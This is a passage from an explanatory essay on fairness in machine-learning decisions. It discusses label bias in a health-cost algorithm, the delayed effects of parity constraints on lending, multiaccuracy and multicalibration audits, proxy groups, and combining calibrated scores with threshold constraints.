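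In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues that models predict convenient stand-ins for what matters, such as a job candidate's similarity to current employees instead of how well the candidate would work. Because accuracy is always measured against a chosen outcome, he concludes that there can be no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A trade-off can still exist in particular cases, such as the original lending example, where the records were correct.

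### Medical costs in place of medical need

The best-known case of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and health systems spend less on Black patients because access to care is unequal. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

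An audit that compared predictions with actual costs would have missed the fault. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Suppose two equally sick patients each need $10,000 of care, but one has trouble getting appointments and receives only $7,000 of it. A model that predicts $10,000 and $7,000 is right about cost, so an auditor would find nothing to correct. Yet the patient who already gets too little care ranks lower for extra help.

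A parity constraint based on cost could make matters worse. In the care programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated, equal opportunity nearly halved the number of Black patients enrolled. The constraint equalised enrolment rates among patients with high costs but did not help sick patients whose costs were low.

Obermeyer and colleagues addressed the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits them with showing that a more direct measure of medical need made the selection of patients more accurate and more equitable. Multiaccuracy becomes useful again once a hospital has such a measure, because an auditor can compare the scores with it and find the patients whose needs the model underestimates.

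### Correcting the label or constraining the decision

Critics of parity constraints can therefore reply that biased labels should be replaced with more accurate ones. The size of a parity rule's correction depends on the gap between groups, not on the size of the error in the records. If the records show that 30% of group B repay, the true figure might be 30%, 40% or 50%. Demographic parity would require the same share of loans for B in all three cases, so its correction would match the error only by chance.

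The reply is strongest when someone can observe the real outcome, or something close to it, for at least some people. That sample may not have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available and balanced by race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible outcomes. It reports that samples of this size are enough to identify the least biased choice.

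Sometimes the real outcome can't be observed, but there is good evidence that the groups' true base rates are equal. That evidence can justify a constraint, but it may also allow a direct correction. In the altered lending example, a lender that knew half of B repay could work out from the recorded 30% that the records miss 40% of B's repayers. Dividing B's scores by 0.6 would restore a score of 0.48 to 0.8, without constraining decisions. Blum and Stangl similarly show that giving more weight to B's recorded repayers works when labelling bias is the only fault.

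*How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines Wick and colleagues' experiments and finds that the weighting method they used corrected for a skewed choice of training cases but not for label bias. Weighting can also fail when two biases offset each other. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, the records mislabel half of B's positive cases and omit two-thirds of its negative cases. The overall share of positives looks right, so reweighting seems unnecessary. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule if the theorem's conditions hold, which makes this the clearest case for using a constraint to repair biased data.

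It is hard to know which case applies. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose paying outsiders to find groups that a model serves badly and to submit better models for them. They warn that this can fix only faults that show up in the data at hand. If a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, the designers probably need better data. But label bias may not produce a high measured error rate, as with the accurate cost predictions.

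Even a little label bias can matter. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared underrepresentation with label bias by removing members of a disadvantaged group from training data and by changing some of the group's positive labels to negative. The false labels reduced fairness much more than the missing people did, mainly by lowering the group's true positive rate. A court with only arrest records, and no independent evidence of how often each group offends, cannot tell whether a fairness constraint would remove this kind of error or add a new one.

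## What decisions do to groups over time

Even perfect records describe people as they were before the lender decided. A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score and a default lowers it, so this year's lending rule affects who applies next year and with what record. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), part of the research on such feedback, cites findings by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once people start using it.

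In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues asked whether parity constraints help disadvantaged groups once this feedback is taken into account. Their co-author Moritz Hardt had helped propose the equal opportunity criterion two years earlier.

### One round of lending

In their model, each person has a credit score x and a chance ρ(x) of repaying. A repaid loan adds a points to the credit score and a default takes away d points. The expected change for a borrower is therefore

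Δ(x) = aρ(x) − d(1 − ρ(x)),

which is positive when ρ(x) is above d/(a + d). If repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. People whom the lender refuses keep the credit score they had.

The change in a group's mean credit score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. Earlier, the lending example weighed the good of a repaid loan against the harm of a default within one period. Here the harm carries forward, because a lower credit score makes the next loan harder to get.

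Liu and colleagues plot an "outcome curve", with the group's acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and Δμ, the change in the group's mean credit score, on the vertical axis. Suppose the lender accepts borrowers in order from the highest credit score down. The curve starts at zero and rises while borrowers are likely to repay. It peaks where the next borrower's expected change in score is zero, then falls because each further borrower is a worse risk than the last. The group improves where the curve is above zero, stagnates where it is at zero, and declines where it is below zero.

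They assume that the lender is more cautious than its borrowers need it to be, because a bank can lose the whole sum it lent but earns only the interest. An unconstrained lender then stops on the rising side of the curve. It never causes the group to decline, but it may leave out people who would have gained. A constraint that makes it lend a little more to the group helps the group, but one that pushes lending far enough past the peak harms it.

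### Which constraint overshoots

How much the lender increases lending to the disadvantaged group depends partly on that group's size. Under demographic parity, the lender must choose one acceptance rate for both groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, bad loans to its members cost the lender less than turning away profitable borrowers in the large group, so it chooses a rate close to the most profitable one for the large group. A small minority is therefore most at risk of receiving too many loans. The same can happen under equal opportunity.

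Equal opportunity can also err in the other direction, by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. If that group has some excellent applicants and many weak ones, its true positive rate may already be higher than the other group's, even though the lender accepts a smaller share of its members. The lender may then equalise the rates by accepting fewer of them. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group with the lower acceptance rate.

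Liu and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity harms it, and cases in which the reverse is true. They could rank the two constraints only when three conditions hold: the groups' credit scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group who scores above its average would raise that average. Under these conditions, equal opportunity raises the disadvantaged group's average score wherever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity lowers it.

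Both constraints do better if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's credit scores. The lender then starts out lending to too few people in that group, so a constraint can increase lending further before it does harm. This agrees with the results on biased records, where a constraint could push a misinformed lender back towards the right decisions.

Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct method. The lender gives up a fixed amount of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's mean credit score as much as possible. It lends up to the peak of the curve, or until it has given up that amount. The calculation doesn't use the other group's acceptance rate, so the lender has no reason to level down, but it does need to know where the peak is.

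### The 2003 credit scores

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used the credit scores from which Hardt and colleagues had estimated the cost of fairness constraints. They compared Black and white borrowers, weighted 18% and 82%. They assumed, rather than estimated from data, that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean credit score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity left it about the same as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered the mean score. Such a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, but a borrower's score rises on average if that chance is above 67%, so the lender can approve many more people before the group's mean score falls.

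### One constraint, three results

A new version of the lending example shows how much the outcome depends on the penalty for default. Each group has 1,000 people. In A, 500 have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 500 have a 0.3 chance. In B, 200 have a 0.9 chance, 360 have a 0.6 chance and 440 have a 0.3 chance. A default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender requires a repayment chance above two-thirds and lends only to people with a 0.9 chance. Its true positive rate is 75% in A and 34% in B.

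The cheapest way for the lender to satisfy equal opportunity is to lend to B's 360 middling-risk applicants as well. This raises B's true positive rate to 75%, changes nothing for A and reduces the lender's profit by about 15%. A repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score. The table shows the change in B's mean score for three default penalties.

| Points lost in a default | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
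|---|---|---|
| 75 | +12.0 | +17.4 |
| 150 | +10.5 | +5.1 |
| 200 | +9.5 | −3.1 |

The loans are the same in every row. A middling-risk borrower has a 0.6 chance of repaying and gaining 75 points, and a 0.4 chance of defaulting and losing d points. The expected change is 45 − 0.4d, so the constraint helps B if d is below 112.5. With a penalty of 150, B still improves, but by less than it would have without the constraint. With a penalty of 200, B declines.

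Real penalties fall on both sides of that line. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (March 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, gives estimates for people newly behind on their student loans. Apollo's *Households with higher FICO scores are harder hit when not paying their student loans* (2025) charts these estimates by starting score. People who began below 620 lost 87 points on average, those between 620 and 659 lost 143, and those above that lost 165 to 171. The constraint would raise B's mean if B's middling risks had credit scores below 620, and lower it if their scores were between 620 and 659. This is only a rough guide, because a late student loan is not the same as a default on a new loan, and the 75 points for repayment are still an assumption.

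Group size also matters in this example. Suppose a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. Unless A were more than about 2.6 times as large as B, lending to B's middling risks would be too expensive, and the lender would level down by refusing more than half of A's good risks.

### When a fairer rule also suits the lender

Liu and colleagues let the lender care only about its first round of profit. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, follow it into a second round. Their lender sets a threshold for each group by minimising

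(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing data, where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. Credit scores then rise and fall much as in Liu and colleagues' model, and the same thresholds meet the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a higher λ turns out at least as good on both counts and better on one. In that case the lower weight was a poor choice for everybody, although it looked like a reasonable compromise on the original data.

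The answer depends on applicants whose chance of repaying equals the lender's threshold, so that lending to them costs the lender nothing on average today. If accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would, then every weight λ below some positive level does worse than some higher one. This result uses a Rawlsian measure of fairness, which, like minimax fairness, depends only on the worse-off group. Under this measure, raising λ never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

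For a lender that neither earns nor loses from refusals, the later gain from accepting one break-even applicant is

l(p⁺ − t),

where l is the loss from a default, t is the threshold and p⁺ is the person's chance of repaying another loan after repaying the first. If l is four times the profit on a repaid loan, t is 0.8 and p⁺ is 0.9, the gain is 0.4 of that profit. The condition therefore holds whenever repaying one loan makes people better risks for the next.

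The formula leaves out the penalty for default because the lender refuses the defaulter next time, but the borrower cannot avoid the penalty. With a threshold of two-thirds and a 200-point penalty, a break-even applicant loses about 17 points on average, and the lender still comes out ahead.

An egalitarian measure, which is based on the gap between groups, adds further conditions. The lender can narrow the gap by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, but it loses the future business of those it turns away. Its gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh this loss. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group after the first round, or the gap could reopen in the opposite direction.

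Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's results can appear to improve because its borrowers have become less likely to repay. This happens when they measure the lender's loss by accuracy, which counts refusing a good risk as a mistake. If a borrower defaults and becomes a worse risk, the lender can then correctly refuse them. In an extreme test, repayment added nothing to a credit score and default took away 150 points. Small weights on fairness then made the lender more accurate in the second round, while the average chance of repaying among Black applicants fell. The improvement disappeared when the loss counted only money made and lost on loans.

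### Their results on credit data

Valdrighi and colleagues used the same 2003 credit scores, with 88% white and 12% Black applicants. They assumed that a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. They measured the burden on each group by its share of refusals. With the Rawlsian measure, a moderate weight on fairness lowered the threshold for Black applicants, barely changed the one for white applicants, and reduced the lender's loss in the second round.

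This effect grew with the reward for repayment. The table shows the smallest weight on fairness that did at least as well as every higher weight, and the threshold for Black applicants at that weight. With no weight on fairness, the threshold was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight not beaten | Threshold for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
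| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

Under the egalitarian measure, which here amounts to demographic parity, the lender made the most profit by putting no weight on fairness. A weight of about 0.4 raised the threshold for white applicants from around 600 to 700. White applicants were the great majority, so the profit lost on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants.

These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, because a group can have fewer refusals and a lower mean credit score at once, and each paper measures a different one of the two. The papers also treat refusals differently. Valdrighi and colleagues take 50 points off the credit score of anyone the lender refuses, while Liu and colleagues take off nothing, noting that a refused application has a small effect compared with a default. The deduction does not change the table, because the lender would refuse those people again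 anyway, but it does change who benefits from a loan. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150, an applicant does better with a loan than with a refusal when their chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% without the deduction.

### When people stop applying

The direction of the effect is no easier to predict over many rounds. Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied where a population settles under a fixed rule and found that parity constraints can either promote equality or widen the gap. Google Research's *ML-fairness-gym* uses simulation to extend Liu and colleagues' lending model to many steps.

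*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models people who apply for loans less often when the lender rejects their group or when the group is relatively poor. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American income data, with the men richer at the start. One lender learned to maximise profit while keeping the true positive rates for men and women close. The rates soon became close, and the constraint had almost no influence after that. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The final wealth gap was 1,087 in the simulation's units, compared with 1,181 for a lender that maximised only profit.

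Another lender, penalised for the wealth gap itself, ended with a gap of 47 and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Under the equal-opportunity version, the share of women who received a loan in each period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%, yet the error rates looked fair because they count only people who apply. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* reports a similar illusion in another simulated lender, which had no fairness constraint and seemed to become fairer because disadvantaged applicants stopped applying.

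In Palit and colleagues' simulation, however, borrowers lose nothing when they default. Their wealth can only rise, so a loan can never harm them. The simulation is useful evidence that equal error rates among applicants can coexist with growing inequality. But it can't show that lending until the wealth gap closes would be good for borrowers, because it leaves out the harm that Liu and colleagues set out to study.

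### When people respond to the rule

In the lending models, a person's chance of repaying is never a choice. Elizabeth Penn and John Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* makes the outcome itself a decision, such as whether to pay a tax. Compliance costs each person some amount c, and a favourable decision is worth r. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

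c ≤ r(TPR − FPR).

When people can choose whether to comply, equalised odds has a justification that it lacks on fixed data, because it gives members of both groups the same reward for complying. If repayment in the original lending example were such a choice, becoming a good risk would raise an applicant's chance of a loan by 60 percentage points in A but only 44 in B. Equalised odds would lower both figures to 41, so everyone would have less reason to become a good risk. Better data about B would strengthen the incentive there without weakening it in A.

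Penn and Patty also describe a 2020 result by Christopher Jung and colleagues that favours equal error rates. If the evidence about individuals is equally good in both groups, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates, even when the groups' base rates differ. The incentive to comply depends on how well the evidence separates people who comply from those who don't, which the base rate does not affect.

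Equal error rates and predictive parity conflict only when base rates differ, so changing people's behaviour can also remove the conflict. Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjust the stakes, r, until both groups comply equally often and their base rates match.

- Without incentives, 50% of one group and 16% of the other comply, and costs are higher throughout the second group. Compliance can be equal only if a favourable decision is worth more to the second group. One solution offers the first group nothing extra and brings both to 50%.
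- The starting rates are again 50% and 16%, but costs vary more widely in the first group. A large enough reward, the same for both, brings each group to 84%.
- The starting rates are 50% and 84%. With equal stakes, the only solution is to penalise compliance until both groups fall to 16%, which is levelling down in behaviour instead of in error rates.

The old conflict therefore disappears, but sometimes only if people who receive the same decision are treated differently. A lender, for example, might have to offer approved borrowers in B better terms than those in A. Penn and Patty say their model suits continuing choices such as tax compliance, not diagnoses or past crimes. Loan repayment is somewhere in between, since a borrower can budget carefully and still lose a job. In related work, *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) proves that the best rule in a basic version of such a model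 is always a single threshold, though the rule may reward people below the threshold instead of above it.

### What data would decide between the models

The lending models differ mainly in what they predict for people near the threshold. Ordinary credit records reveal little about these people, because lenders usually keep data from a single acceptance rule and have no outcomes for the applicants they refused. The most informative study would lend to a random sample of applicants just below the threshold and follow both them and similar applicants whom the lender refused. It would need to report the effects of repayment, default and refusal separately for each range of credit scores, because the penalty for default appears to almost double from the lowest range to the highest in the New York figures.

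The comparison with refused applicants is essential for separating two reasons why people who repay one loan may be more likely to repay the next. The loan may have improved their finances, or they may have been reliable all along and the lender has only now found out. The lender gains in both cases, but the group's prospects improve only in the first. The study should also record who applies again, which would test Palit and colleagues' assumption that refusals discourage a whole group. To test Penn and Patty's model, researchers would need to see whether people behave differently after a lender announces a new rule.

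Random lending would lead some people into default, so researchers have looked for alternatives. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to estimate a new policy's long-term effects from records of past decisions, which works only if the diagram is right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* trains a lending model on outcomes only for the people it accepts. In a simulation with ten credit scores, the model became as fair as one trained on everyone's outcomes, and made more profit. With either method, researchers still need to track borrowers' income and debts as well as their credit scores, because a credit score measures how attractive a person is to lenders and may miss much of what a default does to their life.

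## What multiaccuracy leaves unequal, and how the two approaches combine

Parity constraints can leave a protected group with fewer good loans or worse diagnoses. Multiaccuracy can fail the same group in a different way, because scores that are right on average for the group may still give a lender no help in telling which members are likely to repay.

### One score for everyone in B

In the original lending example, 200 people in B have a 0.8 chance of repaying and 800 have a 0.2 chance. Suppose the lender keeps its informative scores for A but gives everyone in B a score of 0.32. Since 32% of B would repay, the scores are right on average for B and even calibrated within it. If the auditor tests only for membership of A and B, neither multiaccuracy nor multicalibration requires any correction to B's scores. But 0.32 is below the threshold of 0.5, so nobody in B gets a loan, including the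 200 people who would probably repay.

The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* connects this fault with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of where they live. Suppose Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, and that Black and white applicants from the same postcode default about equally often. A bank that wants to discriminate can base its scores on postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated for both races, yet it can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay, though it loses profit. A bank that carelessly leaves out important facts can do the same harm unintentionally.

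A finer test exposes the fault in the lending example. Let c equal 1 for B's 200 likely repayers and 0 for everyone else. They make up a tenth of the 2,000 applicants, and their scores are too low by 0.48, so

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| = 0.10 × 0.48 = 0.048.

The model fails at a tolerance of 0.01, and the correction raises these 200 scores to 0.80. The other 800 people in B have scores that are too high by 0.12, which also gives a bias of 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048. A second correction lowers their scores to 0.20. The lender then makes the same 200 loans in B as in the original example. At a tolerance of 0.05, the model would have passed with both faults uncorrected.

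The auditor can build this test only if it has facts that distinguish the 200 from the rest. If the redlining bank gives the auditor only postcodes, no test can distinguish people who share a postcode, so the scores pass. The auditor also needs outcomes for people in B, and a lender that refuses all of them has none.

With those outcomes, a parity constraint reveals the fault even if nobody knows who the 200 are, because the true positive rate is 80% in A and zero in B. But the constraint does not correct the scores. Everyone in B has the same score, so the lender can only lend to B at random, and equalised odds would require it to lend to A at random too. Its most accurate option would then be to refuse everybody, which is the right decision for 1,180 of the 2,000 applicants. Without the constraint, it makes the right decision for 1,480. Correcting the scores raises the total to 1,600.

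This example also supports Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives. Under equalised odds, learning who the 200 are would raise the lender's correct decisions by 284, from 1,180 to 1,464, compared with only 120 without the constraint.

Other parity constraints can reward a designer for discarding information. *The Mismeasure and Measure of Fairness* shows this with a model that predicts violent reoffending in Broward County. At a threshold of 25%, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. Replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants with their average lowered that rate. By the time the two groups' rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than guessing. The Black defendants whom a court would detain using the altered scores were not the riskiest ones.

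### What an auditor can miss

An auditor can find only faults that show up in the tests it can learn. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that an auditor that reliably detects only patterns above a certain strength is limited in the multiaccuracy it can guarantee. For example, an auditor that detects patterns of strength 0.10 or more can make scores multiaccurate to within 0.10, but in general no method that relies on it can guarantee a tolerance below 0.05. The bias of 0.048 against B's likely repayers could therefore survive. Casacuberta and colleagues also show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no general method can turn an auditor that finds strong patterns into one that finds weaker ones.

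Small groups cause a different problem, because an auditor that corrects scores using data from only a few people may make the scores worse. Suppose an audit sample contains 1,000 people and a group makes up 0.5% of it, so the auditor sees five members. If half of all people in the group repay, the share observed in the sample will typically be off by about 22 percentage points by chance. With a sample of 100,000 people, the auditor sees 500 members and the typical error falls to about two points.

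Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, therefore left out groups that made up less than 0.5% of a dataset. They also warn against setting the minimum too high, because auditing only large groups may achieve little more than ordinary calibration. On small datasets, their results also depended on how they measured calibration error. For one decision tree, multicalibration reduced the error in the worst-served group from 0.26 to 0.16 on a standard measure, but a smoother measure showed no clear improvement (0.17 to 0.16).

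Someone also has to choose the tests. Only a perfect model could serve every possible group well, because any imperfect model fails the group made up of everyone it gets wrong. Hansen and colleagues instead chose, for each dataset, 10 to 20 overlapping groups that they expected practitioners to consider sensitive, such as Black women or married people over 60. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant groups and had no guidelines. An engineer who lists only races would miss the constant score in B.

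### Auditing without group labels

Many organisations do not know their customers' or patients' race, because the law restricts access to it or nobody recorded it. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show what an auditor can still learn from a proxy, a rule that guesses group membership from other data. They assume that somebody with access to the true labels builds the proxy and reports e, the share of people whom it misclassifies. If m is the squared error of the model's scores, then

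bias in the true group ≤ bias in the proxy group + min(e, √(em)).

Both biases are averages over the whole population, as in the definition of multiaccuracy. A similar bound applies to multicalibration. The extra term is small if the proxy or the model is accurate enough.

The squared error in the original lending example is 0.16. Suppose a proxy for B misclassifies 4% of applicants, and the scores are exactly right on average for the people it places in B. The extra term is the smaller of 0.04 and 0.08, so the bias in the true group is at most 0.04. Since B is half the population, its scores are wrong by at most 0.08 on average. The same bound would be almost useless for a group that made up 5% of the population, because it would allow an average error of 0.80.

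A low error rate can also make a proxy look better than it is. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a proxy that never assigns anyone to it is wrong only 2% of the time. When Bharti and colleagues inferred race from census data on Californians, the proxy for Black women misclassified 2.7% of people, while the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2%. The difference may partly reflect how few Black women there are.

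Bharti and colleagues then used the proxies to make models multicalibrated. The table shows the worst-case bound for any true group when the original model was a decision tree.

| Task | Missing information | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predict public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

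The true labels were available for checking, and the real errors were below the bounds. Two other X-ray models, including a neural network trained on the images, already had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and further correction barely helped.

These bounds can show a hospital that a model might be badly wrong for some group, but they provide limited reassurance. A bound of 0.13 alone does not limit how wrong the model could be for a group that makes up less than 13% of the population. Separate bounds for small groups can be tighter. Bharti and colleagues also acknowledge that guessing people's race or sex can threaten their privacy or reinforce discrimination.

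### When ordinary training is enough

Training a model in the usual way can make it multiaccurate without an auditor. Logistic regression, for example, gives each fact about a person a weight and adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy. If one of those facts is membership of a group, with c(x) equal to 1 for members, the derivative of the average error with respect to its weight is

E[c(x)(f(x) − y)].

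Training moves this derivative towards zero, and multiaccuracy requires it to be close to zero. So if a lender's logistic regression includes membership of B, its scores will be right on average for B, at least on its training data. If membership of B is the only fact it uses for those applicants, it will give them all a score of 0.32.

Hansen and colleagues tested how often extra correction is worthwhile, using nine datasets: five tables of facts about people, two collections of text and two of images. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of post-processing, multicalibration and ordinary recalibration. For multicalibration, they used Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm and a newer family of algorithms, running them more than 45,000 times with different settings. Ordinary recalibration ignores groups. A common version, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve from scores to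 observed outcomes across the whole population.

The table gives example calibration errors for the worst-served group. Lower figures are better, and the multicalibration column shows the result for the better of the two kinds of algorithm.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
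| Language model, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On the tabular data, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression usually had little to gain from multicalibration. The difference in the first row is within the margin of error. Multicalibration helped more with models whose scores tend to be poorly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, a simple method that treats facts about a person as independent. But isotonic regression often did nearly as well, with no settings to tune and far less computation.

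Mortgage applications were an exception among the tabular datasets, because multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. For the neural network, the best result required holding back 40% of the training data for the correction, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On text and images, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, including one where it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

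These results are compatible with the large gains in Kim and colleagues' face tests. That study audited its classifier on a more balanced set of faces than the one used for training, whereas Hansen and colleagues trained, corrected and tested each model on parts of the same dataset. An audit can find more errors when the people a model serves differ from those it was trained on.

### Multicalibration at Meta

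Compared with Hansen and colleagues, Tax and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. With their method, MCGrad, engineers specify only the relevant features, such as age and country, and the method finds the groups itself. It trains small decision trees on those features and the model's current score to correct the remaining errors. Because the score is an input, a tree can pick out, for example, people over 60 with scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The method repeats this with the new scores and stops when another round would make predictions worse on data it has set aside.

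Tax and colleagues started with logistic regression on 11 public datasets and checked many automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. It also improved standard measures of predictive performance, so Tax and colleagues dispute Hansen and colleagues' warning about a possible trade-off.

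The size of the datasets may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% on the smallest dataset, with about 11,000 people, but by 93% on one with 3.2 million. Hansen and colleagues, whose datasets had between 10,000 and 200,000 rows, also found that multicalibration works best with plenty of data. The studies also measure error differently. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount expected by chance, so the same error counts for more in a larger group. This guards against false alarms, but it can give a large error in a small group very little weight.

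Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. In live comparisons on 27 models, it significantly outperformed the existing calibration method on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. On another platform, it improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models. A few got worse, mostly because engineers had specified the training or test data wrongly.

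The figures from live use are averages over all users, so they do not show whether any protected group gained. They help explain why a company would adopt multicalibration without a regulator requiring it. Meta's engineers cared about calibration within groups but would not accept worse overall predictions to get it. By contrast, Meta built its system for balancing the audiences of housing advertisements to comply with a legal settlement.

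### Correct the scores, then constrain the decisions

A lender can correct its scores and still constrain the decisions it bases on them, as long as it gives up predictive parity.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, turn this into a general method. The lender first makes its scores multicalibrated, then chooses a parity constraint and calculates the thresholds that satisfy it. For equal false positive rates, each group g has a weight λ(g). Let β(g) be the share of all defaulters who belong to g, and let g(x) be 1 if the applicant belongs to g and 0 if not. For each applicant, the method calculates

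Λ = Σ λ(g) × (g(x) − β(g)),

and lends if the score is above (1 + Λ)/(2 + Λ), provided that 2 + Λ is positive. If every weight is zero, the threshold is 0.5. In the lending example, 42% of defaulters are in A. Giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0 would therefore raise the threshold in A to about 0.61 and lower it in B to about 0.37.

If an applicant belongs to several groups, such as women and people over 60, the formula adds up those groups' weights. Ten overlapping groups therefore need only ten weights, whereas setting a separate threshold for every combination could require 1,024. To find the weights, an algorithm applies the current thresholds, estimates each group's false positive rate, adjusts the weights of groups whose rates are too far from the average, and repeats. The final rule chooses at random among the rules from all the rounds, so the objection to deciding by lot still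 applies.

The algorithm estimates false positive rates from the scores, without knowing who defaulted. An applicant with a score of 0.8, for example, adds 0.2 to the estimated number of defaulters. If a group's scores are wrong, the constraint may hold for the estimated rates but not for the actual ones, so multicalibration comes first.

The order also matters for borrowers. The table compares the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates before and after an auditor corrects B's scores. Before the correction, everyone in B has a score of 0.32. In both cases, A keeps its 500 loans and its false positive rate of 20%.

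| | One score for B | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in B | 200 | 320 |
| Loan, repays | 64 | 184 |
| Loan, defaults | 136 | 136 |
| False positive rate in B | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate in B | 20% | 57.5% |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000 | 1,408 | 1,528 |

Both columns satisfy the constraint equally, but correcting the scores nearly triples the number of people in B who receive loans and repay them. Even with corrected scores, the constraint reduces the number of correct decisions, which would be 1,600 without it. To bring B's false positive rate up to A's, the lender gives loans to 120 randomly chosen people in B who are unlikely to repay, and 96 of them default.

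Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the combined method is nearly as accurate as the best rule that meets the same constraint within a chosen class of models. If the scores are multicalibrated to within α, its error rate is higher by at most

5α + 4√α,

and the gaps between groups are at most slightly wider. The scores must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the models in the class, for combinations of the two and, if groups overlap, for certain threshold rules. The guarantee is weak unless α is very small. With α at 0.01, the formula allows 45 percentage points of extra error, and with α at 0.0001 it allows about 4. Small groups also get less protection, because the permitted gap grows as a group's share of the population shrinks.

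Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the second step on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by race and sex. It met their target for false positive rates, and large reductions in the gaps lowered accuracy only slightly. But they had not made the scores multicalibrated, so the experiment does not show how much the first step adds.

The main practical advantage is that a lender with multicalibrated scores can tighten, loosen, replace or remove the constraint without retraining, and can work out what it would lose under each option before choosing. Training a model under one constraint may destroy information that the lender would need under another. The lender still faces the legal problem with separate cut-offs, since the thresholds depend on each applicant's groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that American consumer lenders may use race when designing and auditing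 a system but not when deciding on an application.

### Bias bounties

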